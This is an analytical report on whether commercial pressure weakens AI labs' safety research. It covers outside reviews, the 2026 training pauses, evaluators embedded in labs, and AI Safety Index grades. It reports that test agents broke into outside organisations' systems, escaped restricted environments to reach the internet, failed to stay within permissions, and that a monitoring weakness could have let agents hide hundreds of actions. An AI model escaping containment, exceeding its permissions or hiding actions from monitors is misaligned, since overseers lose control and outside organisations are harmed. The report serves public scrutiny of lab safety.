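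The review also came too late to affect the release. Customers got Opus 4.6 in early February, METR began its official review on 6 March, and it published the result on 8 May. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but let METR publish without redactions. METR expected Anthropic to correct its description of the survey. METR had been milder about Anthropic's sabotage report on the same model. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally presented the evidence clearly.

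Outside review isn't automatic, however. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted that Anthropic's trust could have requested an outside review of the August report but hadn't. He also complained that Anthropic conceded versions of his objections in the report without changing its conclusions.

### The pauses of 2026

The best evidence that labs will make real sacrifices for safety comes from the second half of 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic then disclosed that Claude models had escaped test environments and entered outside organisations' systems. Both companies paused some of their work, and OpenAI did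 so again after another agent escaped in September.

| Company | When | What it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Reinforcement learning for its latest models meant for release |
| OpenAI | Until 28 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run |
| Anthropic | Several weeks, described on 31 August | Outside cyber evaluations and its riskier training environments |
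| OpenAI | 11 days, until 1 October | Training, evaluation and internal tool use with its most capable models |

(In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and the training process rewards it for doing well.)

The August pause was partial. OpenAI kept running smaller training runs and evaluations, and Fortune reports that other research and work on customer products also continued. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) states that the company's new security measures had caused great cost and delay to its frontier research, but it gives no figure.

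The lab now uses other AI systems to monitor its models more closely during training and testing. It estimates that this takes about 20% as much computing power as running the models. Most of this monitoring is protection rather than research, so it wouldn't show up as safety research in a lab's accounts.

Two other changes affect research more directly. When OpenAI moved its paused work on Astra, its most powerful model, to more secure systems, it gave priority to safety and alignment research for some weeks. OpenAI also set a 30-minute limit for investigating the most serious alarms. If staff can't establish by then that an alarm is false, they are supposed to stop the activity. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, whereas before a launch it usually falls on the safety team. OpenAI hasn't published how often staff have stopped an activity under this rule.

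The September pause covered more work but was shorter. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI contained the incident, then had teams of AI agents search for other ways out. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying the agents escaped from restricted environments and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses the agents found, barred internet access from the training environments, and resumed on 1 October.

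The work done during that pause also helped people outside the company. OpenAI's agents found a security flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, and the company reported it so that others could protect themselves. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, described the company's new containment methods, which other labs could copy.

These pauses were short compared with the time between model releases. An 11-day pause is about 15% of the 73 days between Anthropic's releases of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The pauses delayed future models, but OpenAI could still sell those it had already trained, and it launched GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September, during the second pause.

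### The release OpenAI cancelled

The clearest known case of a safety finding stopping a commercial release is OpenAI's decision on 28 September to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions in internal tests. OpenAI had already paid to train the model, and there was no known incident in which it had harmed anyone outside the company.

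It still doesn't settle how OpenAI would treat every kind of danger. An agent that goes beyond its instructions is a bad product as well as a dangerous one, so cancelling a model that customers loved but that endangered other people would be stronger evidence. OpenAI did something closer to that with the original GPT-6 Astra. After OpenAI's own tests suggested that the model might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, the highest in its Preparedness Framework, the company released it in September but limited its full cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Some customers would presumably have paid well for those abilities.

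The cancellation may also have only delayed the product line. A few weeks later, thezvi was expecting version 6.2 of both Astra and Sol.

### Evaluators inside the labs

On 12 September, Dario Amodei promised to bring independent evaluators into Anthropic with access comparable to an employee's, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match this. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why the labs needed more than tests of finished models. Such tests come too late to prevent incidents like the Hugging Face attack, and they can't show whether a company's procedures work, for example whether its monitors cover every use of a model.

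Anthropic chose METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as independent evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), and METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Accenture is an odd choice for an independent check. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, that the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, and that a group of evaluators has opposed such commercial ties in an open letter.

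Money is also a problem for non-profit evaluators, which need donors if they fund their own work to avoid depending on the labs. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist, told CNBC that evaluators need a viable business model (*AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026).

OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. According to Zvi, Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and can set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will act more as a contractor than an inspector because it will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

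Apollo must let OpenAI remove confidential information, but OpenAI can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Zvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's promise, because evaluators get access for particular projects rather than the general access an employee has. He also notes that OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House accord on AI, which the main US labs signed in late September, and didn't mention Altman's earlier promise.

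An early result suggests that outsiders can find weaknesses the labs miss. In a pilot review of OpenAI's internal monitoring, METR and Redwood Research found several new ones, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses affecting the safeguards it actually uses, but METR and Redwood haven't verified this.

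It is less certain whether such findings will change releases. Apollo Research warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that the arrangement may achieve little if companies give its results little weight in their decisions. Neither lab seems to have given an evaluator the power to stop a release, though publishing findings can put pressure on a lab.

### Why the labs paused

The order of events suggests that public incidents were a major reason for the August pause. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. In its technical report on the attack, OpenAI conceded that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner, but these internal warnings weren't enough to make it stop in time.

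OpenAI also gave its tests of Astra as a separate reason for slowing down. On 7 August, after deciding that the model might have reached the Critical level, the company required monitoring whenever Astra used tools. An evaluation result therefore changed how OpenAI's researchers could use the model, as a framework is meant to ensure. It didn't keep Astra off the market for long, since the release began less than four weeks later. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework.

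Legal risk probably mattered too. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, any of which might complain or sue, and the US Federal Trade Commission has opened an industry-wide investigation. Anthropic had confidentially submitted a draft of its share filing on 1 June, before the summer's disclosures. A company about to sell shares has good legal reasons to disclose serious failures, because investors can sue if it hides them. In the final version of the filing, Anthropic warned that people could sue it over harm caused by its models. CBS News quotes the company as adding that even the entire insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophe.

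A pause made for legal reasons is still evidence that commerce can restrain a lab, since fear of lawsuits is one way it might do so. But this fear works best when outsiders know about the harm. It gives a lab much less reason to act on a worrying experiment that outsiders haven't heard of, and such experiments are far more common in safety research than public scandals. The cancelled Astra model is encouraging because it comes closer to a lab acting on a concern outsiders didn't know about, although OpenAI made the decision under close public scrutiny. David Robinson's complaint that OpenAI rushes from launch to launch concerned ordinary releases, which the pauses barely affected.

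The pauses are also evidence against the simplest version of the racing argument, since OpenAI and Anthropic both accepted delays while competing closely. Each may have found this easier because the other had similar trouble at about the same time and couldn't take full advantage. Nobody has yet seen what either would do if it alone had to stop for several months.

### Slowing down only together

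Thezvi believes that embedded evaluators are the only step towards a slower pace that Anthropic will take without the rest of the industry. He also says that its central business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. This is his wording, not the company's, but it is consistent with a warning in Anthropic's share filing, which Yeni Şafak quotes, that safety measures could slow the company down relative to its rivals.

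A list of warnings to investors is a poor guide to what executives would do in a crisis, though. Anthropic had paused some training on its own two months before it filed. thezvi thinks the company is playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, as it might well do when asking people to buy shares. The filing is better evidence that Anthropic doesn't want investors to expect a long pause on its own.

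The argument for this position is the usual one for having a careful lab at the frontier. But every lab can claim to be more careful than the others, and if they all do, none of them slows down. Anthropic has at least promised to work on this problem. By 15 January 2027, it intends to publish options for governments to control the pace of AI development, or explain why it decided not to.

An industry-wide slowdown would require a government to impose it or competitors to agree to it, and antitrust law makes such an agreement risky. CNBC reports that President Trump has praised the companies for policing themselves and signalled that he will let them continue.

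## Comparisons between companies

Before-and-after comparisons can't separate the effects of commercialization from the effects of better models. Comparing companies with each other avoids part of that problem. The most commercial companies should do less safety research for their size than the others if commercialization weakens it, and at least as much if commercialization strengthens it.

### What a fair comparison would need

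AI companies differ in many ways besides how commercial they are, and any of these differences could explain why one does more for safety than another. Anthropic's founders were already worried about safety when they left OpenAI, so the company would probably have done a lot of safety research under any business model. DeepMind is 13 years older than xAI. Chinese companies must label AI-generated content and report incidents under national rules. An ideal experiment would compare otherwise identical labs, with half selling products and half receiving the same amount of money in grants.

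Companies also affect each other, so comparing them can miss the effect of commercialization. If competition made every lab cut its testing by a third, their ranking would stay the same, and a comparison between them would show no effect.

Something similar may have happened to promises to pause development, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all loosened. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind's first safety framework said the company "would" put a model on hold if it lacked the right safeguards. The second version said the company's response "may" include this, and later versions made no such commitment. In April 2026 Meta replaced an instruction to stop development at its highest risk level with one to continue with safeguards. Because all four competitors loosened their promises, ranking them against each other can't show why they did so.

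### The AI Safety Index

The widest available comparison is the AI Safety Index, which the Future of Life Institute publishes about twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts in AI and its governance, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, graded nine companies. The institute gave them evidence from company documents, news reports, outside tests and a survey that five of the companies answered. The evidence stops at 3 June, so the grades don't reflect the attack on Hugging Face or the pauses that followed it.

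The reviewers graded each company in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. The Future of Life Institute averaged the reviewers' grades in each area, then averaged the six areas. An A is worth 4 points, a C is worth 2, and an F is worth 0. The December scores below come from the institute's previous edition.

| Company | Score, December 2025 | Score, July 2026 | Safety papers, 2023 to May 2026 |
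|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) | 46 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) | 28 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) | 40 |
| Meta | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) | 9 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D−) | 0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 (D−) | 0.87 (D−) | 4 |
| xAI | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) | 0 |
| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 (F) | 0 |

Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. This may be partly because Meta answered the July survey after skipping the December one, while xAI did the reverse. xAI's grades dropped most in governance and information sharing, where not answering questions hurts a company's grade most. Meta had also published a fuller safety framework, which earned it a better grade even though the new version dropped the instruction to stop.

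The small changes at the top mean very little. Two of December's eight reviewers had left the panel, a new one had joined, and the institute had added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use. If all seven reviewers grade an area and one of them changes a company's grade by a full letter, the company's overall score moves by about 0.02 (one seventh of one sixth). OpenAI went from a C+ to a C when its score fell by 0.03.

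The institute campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, so it isn't a neutral party. Its 37 indicators include whether a company answers the institute's survey and whether it has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. However, the institute leaves the grading to the reviewers, who choose how much weight to give each indicator.

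The more important limitation for judging safety research is that the index mostly measures other things. Technical safety research is one of four indicators in the existential safety area, which is one of six areas. If areas and indicators were weighted equally, this indicator would make up about 4% of the overall score, and support for outside researchers would add another 4%.

The reviewers found that none of the top three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, had an explicit strategy for keeping very advanced AI under control. They still graded these three above the other six in that area because the three had done more research and given more help to outside researchers. Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, DeepMind got a D, and the other six failed. The top three published 114 of the 127 papers in the table, or 90%.

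Mistral, which lets people download and modify its models, told the news agency AFP that the index doesn't suit its way of developing AI, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. That is a fair objection to some indicators, since a company can't close the account of someone who runs a model on their own computer. But losing control of a model after release is a reason to test it more thoroughly beforehand, and the objection doesn't explain why Mistral has published no safety research. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that downloadable models also fared worst in another comparison, of how models behave as autonomous agents.

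### Grades and revenue

OpenAI and Anthropic are the two graded companies whose AI revenue is easiest to compare, because neither has a large older business.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Annualised revenue, August 2025 | Over $5 billion | $13 billion |
| Index score, December 2025 | 2.67 | 2.31 |
| Annualised revenue, 2026 | $46 billion | About $50 billion |
| Index score, July 2026 | 2.66 | 2.28 |

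The August 2025 figures come from Reuters, as cited by Inc. Russia. Anthropic's 2026 figure is four times its revenue for April to June, which Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* gives as $11.56 billion. OpenAI's 2026 figure is the single-source estimate from The Paypers, so it could be far from the true number.

These two large sellers of AI came first and second in both editions. Google and Meta, which earn far more than either, mostly from advertising, came third and fourth in July. The companies with the most revenue therefore don't have the worst grades, which is some evidence against the view that selling products is generally bad for safety.

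A correlation between revenue and safety grades doesn't show that revenue makes companies safer. Companies with the most capable models tend to earn more, and they also have more dangers to test for and face more government pressure to do so. Large companies can afford staff to write safety frameworks and answer surveys, both of which raise their grades. A reputation for safety may also increase revenue by attracting business customers. And revenue doesn't guarantee much safety research, since Meta published 9 safety papers while DeepMind, whose parent company also earns most of its revenue from advertising, published 40.

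Changes over time are a somewhat better test because they compare each company with itself. Anthropic's annualised revenue grew roughly ninefold between the two dates in the table, while its score fell by 0.01. If revenue strongly improved or damaged the practices the index grades, the score might have changed more. But companies may need more than a few months to change their practices, and reviewers may expect more from a company as its models become more powerful.

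xAI is probably the best match for Anthropic. Both are young American companies that raised huge sums and compete for many of the same customers. Both were once benefit corporations too, though xAI gave up that status in May 2024, according to the Future of Life Institute. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, in a deal that valued it at about $250 billion. Anthropic scored 2.66 and xAI 0.65. Commercial pressure can hardly explain a gap that large between two companies that both face it, so the aims of the people in charge probably matter a great deal.

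### Organisations without products

The index can't compare companies that sell AI with labs that don't, because the institute chooses companies largely from a public ranking of released models. It doesn't include Ilya Sutskever's company Safe Superintelligence, which set out to avoid products and is the closest thing to a test of what a well-funded private lab does without them.

Safe Superintelligence seems to have published no safety research. Its staff may be doing excellent work in private, but nobody else can check it or build on it. With no products or customers, the company avoids the pressure of launch dates. But it has investors, and its ideas are most of what it owns, so it has a strong reason to keep them from competitors. When OpenAI promised in 2015 to publish freely, it was funded by donations.

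Non-profits and government bodies have published much more.

| Organisation | Examples of its work | What it can't do alone |
|---|---|---|
| MATS | 48 safety papers at the big conferences, more than any frontier lab led | Retrain the best closed models or study their inner workings |
| METR | Measurements of how long a task AI can complete, a study of cheating, reviews of Anthropic's risk reports | Test an unreleased model |
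| Redwood Research | A review, with METR, of how OpenAI monitors its own agents | Watch agents at work inside a lab |
| Center for AI Safety | *Safetywashing*, and benchmarks that the index uses | See how millions of customers use a model |
| UK AI Security Institute | Tests of models from OpenAI and Anthropic | Keep a model for longer than the lab allows |

MATS and the non-profits can do theory, design tests and study any publicly available model, but their main problem is access. Anthropic and OpenAI both offer outside safety researchers credit for using their models, usually up to $1,000, and reserve deeper access for a few trusted testers. METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max up to 32 million tokens per attempt at a task. At a hypothetical price of $5 per million tokens, a full attempt would cost $160, so $1,000 would pay for only six, and METR's evaluation had 170 tasks. Credit also doesn't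 let researchers retrain the model, which experiments like Hubinger's require.

Downloadable models fill much of this gap. Researchers can retrain them and examine their inner workings, and DeepSeek even releases versions saved partway through training. A company with an F and no safety papers can therefore be more useful to an outside researcher than its grade suggests. These models are only about four months behind the best closed ones, so Anthropic's argument that safety research requires owning a frontier model looks weaker than it did in 2023. The argument still holds for studying the newest models before release and how a lab's own agents behave.

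Even the non-commercial research isn't fully separate from commerce. In February 2026 OpenAI committed $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund for independent research that the UK institute created. Lab employees also supervise MATS projects. If the labs had never become businesses, these organisations would have had fewer capable models to study and less money from the labs, but the risks they study might also have been smaller.

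### Anthropic

Anthropic is the hardest case for both critics and defenders of commercialization. It is one of the fastest-growing companies in history and gets the best safety grades, but it has also given up some of its strictest promises, even though it was the company that cared most about safety at the start.

Several findings favour the defenders. Anthropic came first in both editions of the index, led five of the six areas in July, and has published the most papers on the institute's list. It also refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its models because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract as a result, according to the Future of Life Institute. The panel still criticised some of its other military work. Anthropic's caution hasn't kept buyers away. In September 2026 it had more than 11,900 customers that had each spent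 at least $100,000 in the past year, up from about 950 a year earlier, according to Financial Express, though many of them may have chosen Claude simply because it writes code well.

Anthropic has also been unusually open with investors about danger. About 80 of the 261 pages in its draft prospectus (31%) covered risks, compared with 38 of 277 (14%) in that of SpaceX, which owns xAI (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*). This is weak evidence of caution, because such warnings also protect a company from lawsuits. Anthropic also says in its prospectus that it believes the market will reward trustworthy AI.

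The critics can point to the dropped pledge to pause and to safety's 6% share of research computing. Anthropic told investors that new models drive its revenue and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is part of staying at the frontier. Wang and Soni note that the company released a new Opus model ten days after Dario Amodei published his essay on slowing down.

Anthropic's grade for risk assessment, the area closest to testing before release, fell from a B to a C+ between the two editions. OpenAI's did too, which suggests either a common cause or stricter reviewers. The Future of Life Institute had already complained in December that Anthropic now used customers' conversations for training by default. It also found that Anthropic's latest risk assessment lacked a human uplift trial, an experiment that measures how much a model helps people cause harm.

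One reviewer judged in July that Anthropic's retreat on its safety framework had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". If so, a leading lab has partly had the opposite of the hoped-for effect on its rivals, making it easier for them to loosen their rules instead of encouraging them to raise their standards. The reviewer doesn't prove this, and OpenAI had already written its exception for rivals' actions ten months before Anthropic dropped its pledge.

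The index is also a poor measure of what Anthropic's critics care about most, because a detailed policy can get a better grade than a strict one. Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks rose from a C+ to a B− in the edition after it dropped the pledge. The panel called the new framework the most detailed of the nine companies', but the institute also urged Anthropic to reverse the change.

Anthropic looks good compared with its rivals but worse compared with its own earlier promises. The comparison with rivals mostly reflects who founded the company. The comparison with its past is more direct evidence of commercialization's effects, because the founders are still in charge while the business has changed completely, although its models have also become far more powerful. Thezvi expects the founders to run Anthropic more or less indefinitely. Once enough of them leave, control would pass to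 its trust, which he considers a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Until then, it won't be clear how much of Anthropic's safety research the business would support without its founders.
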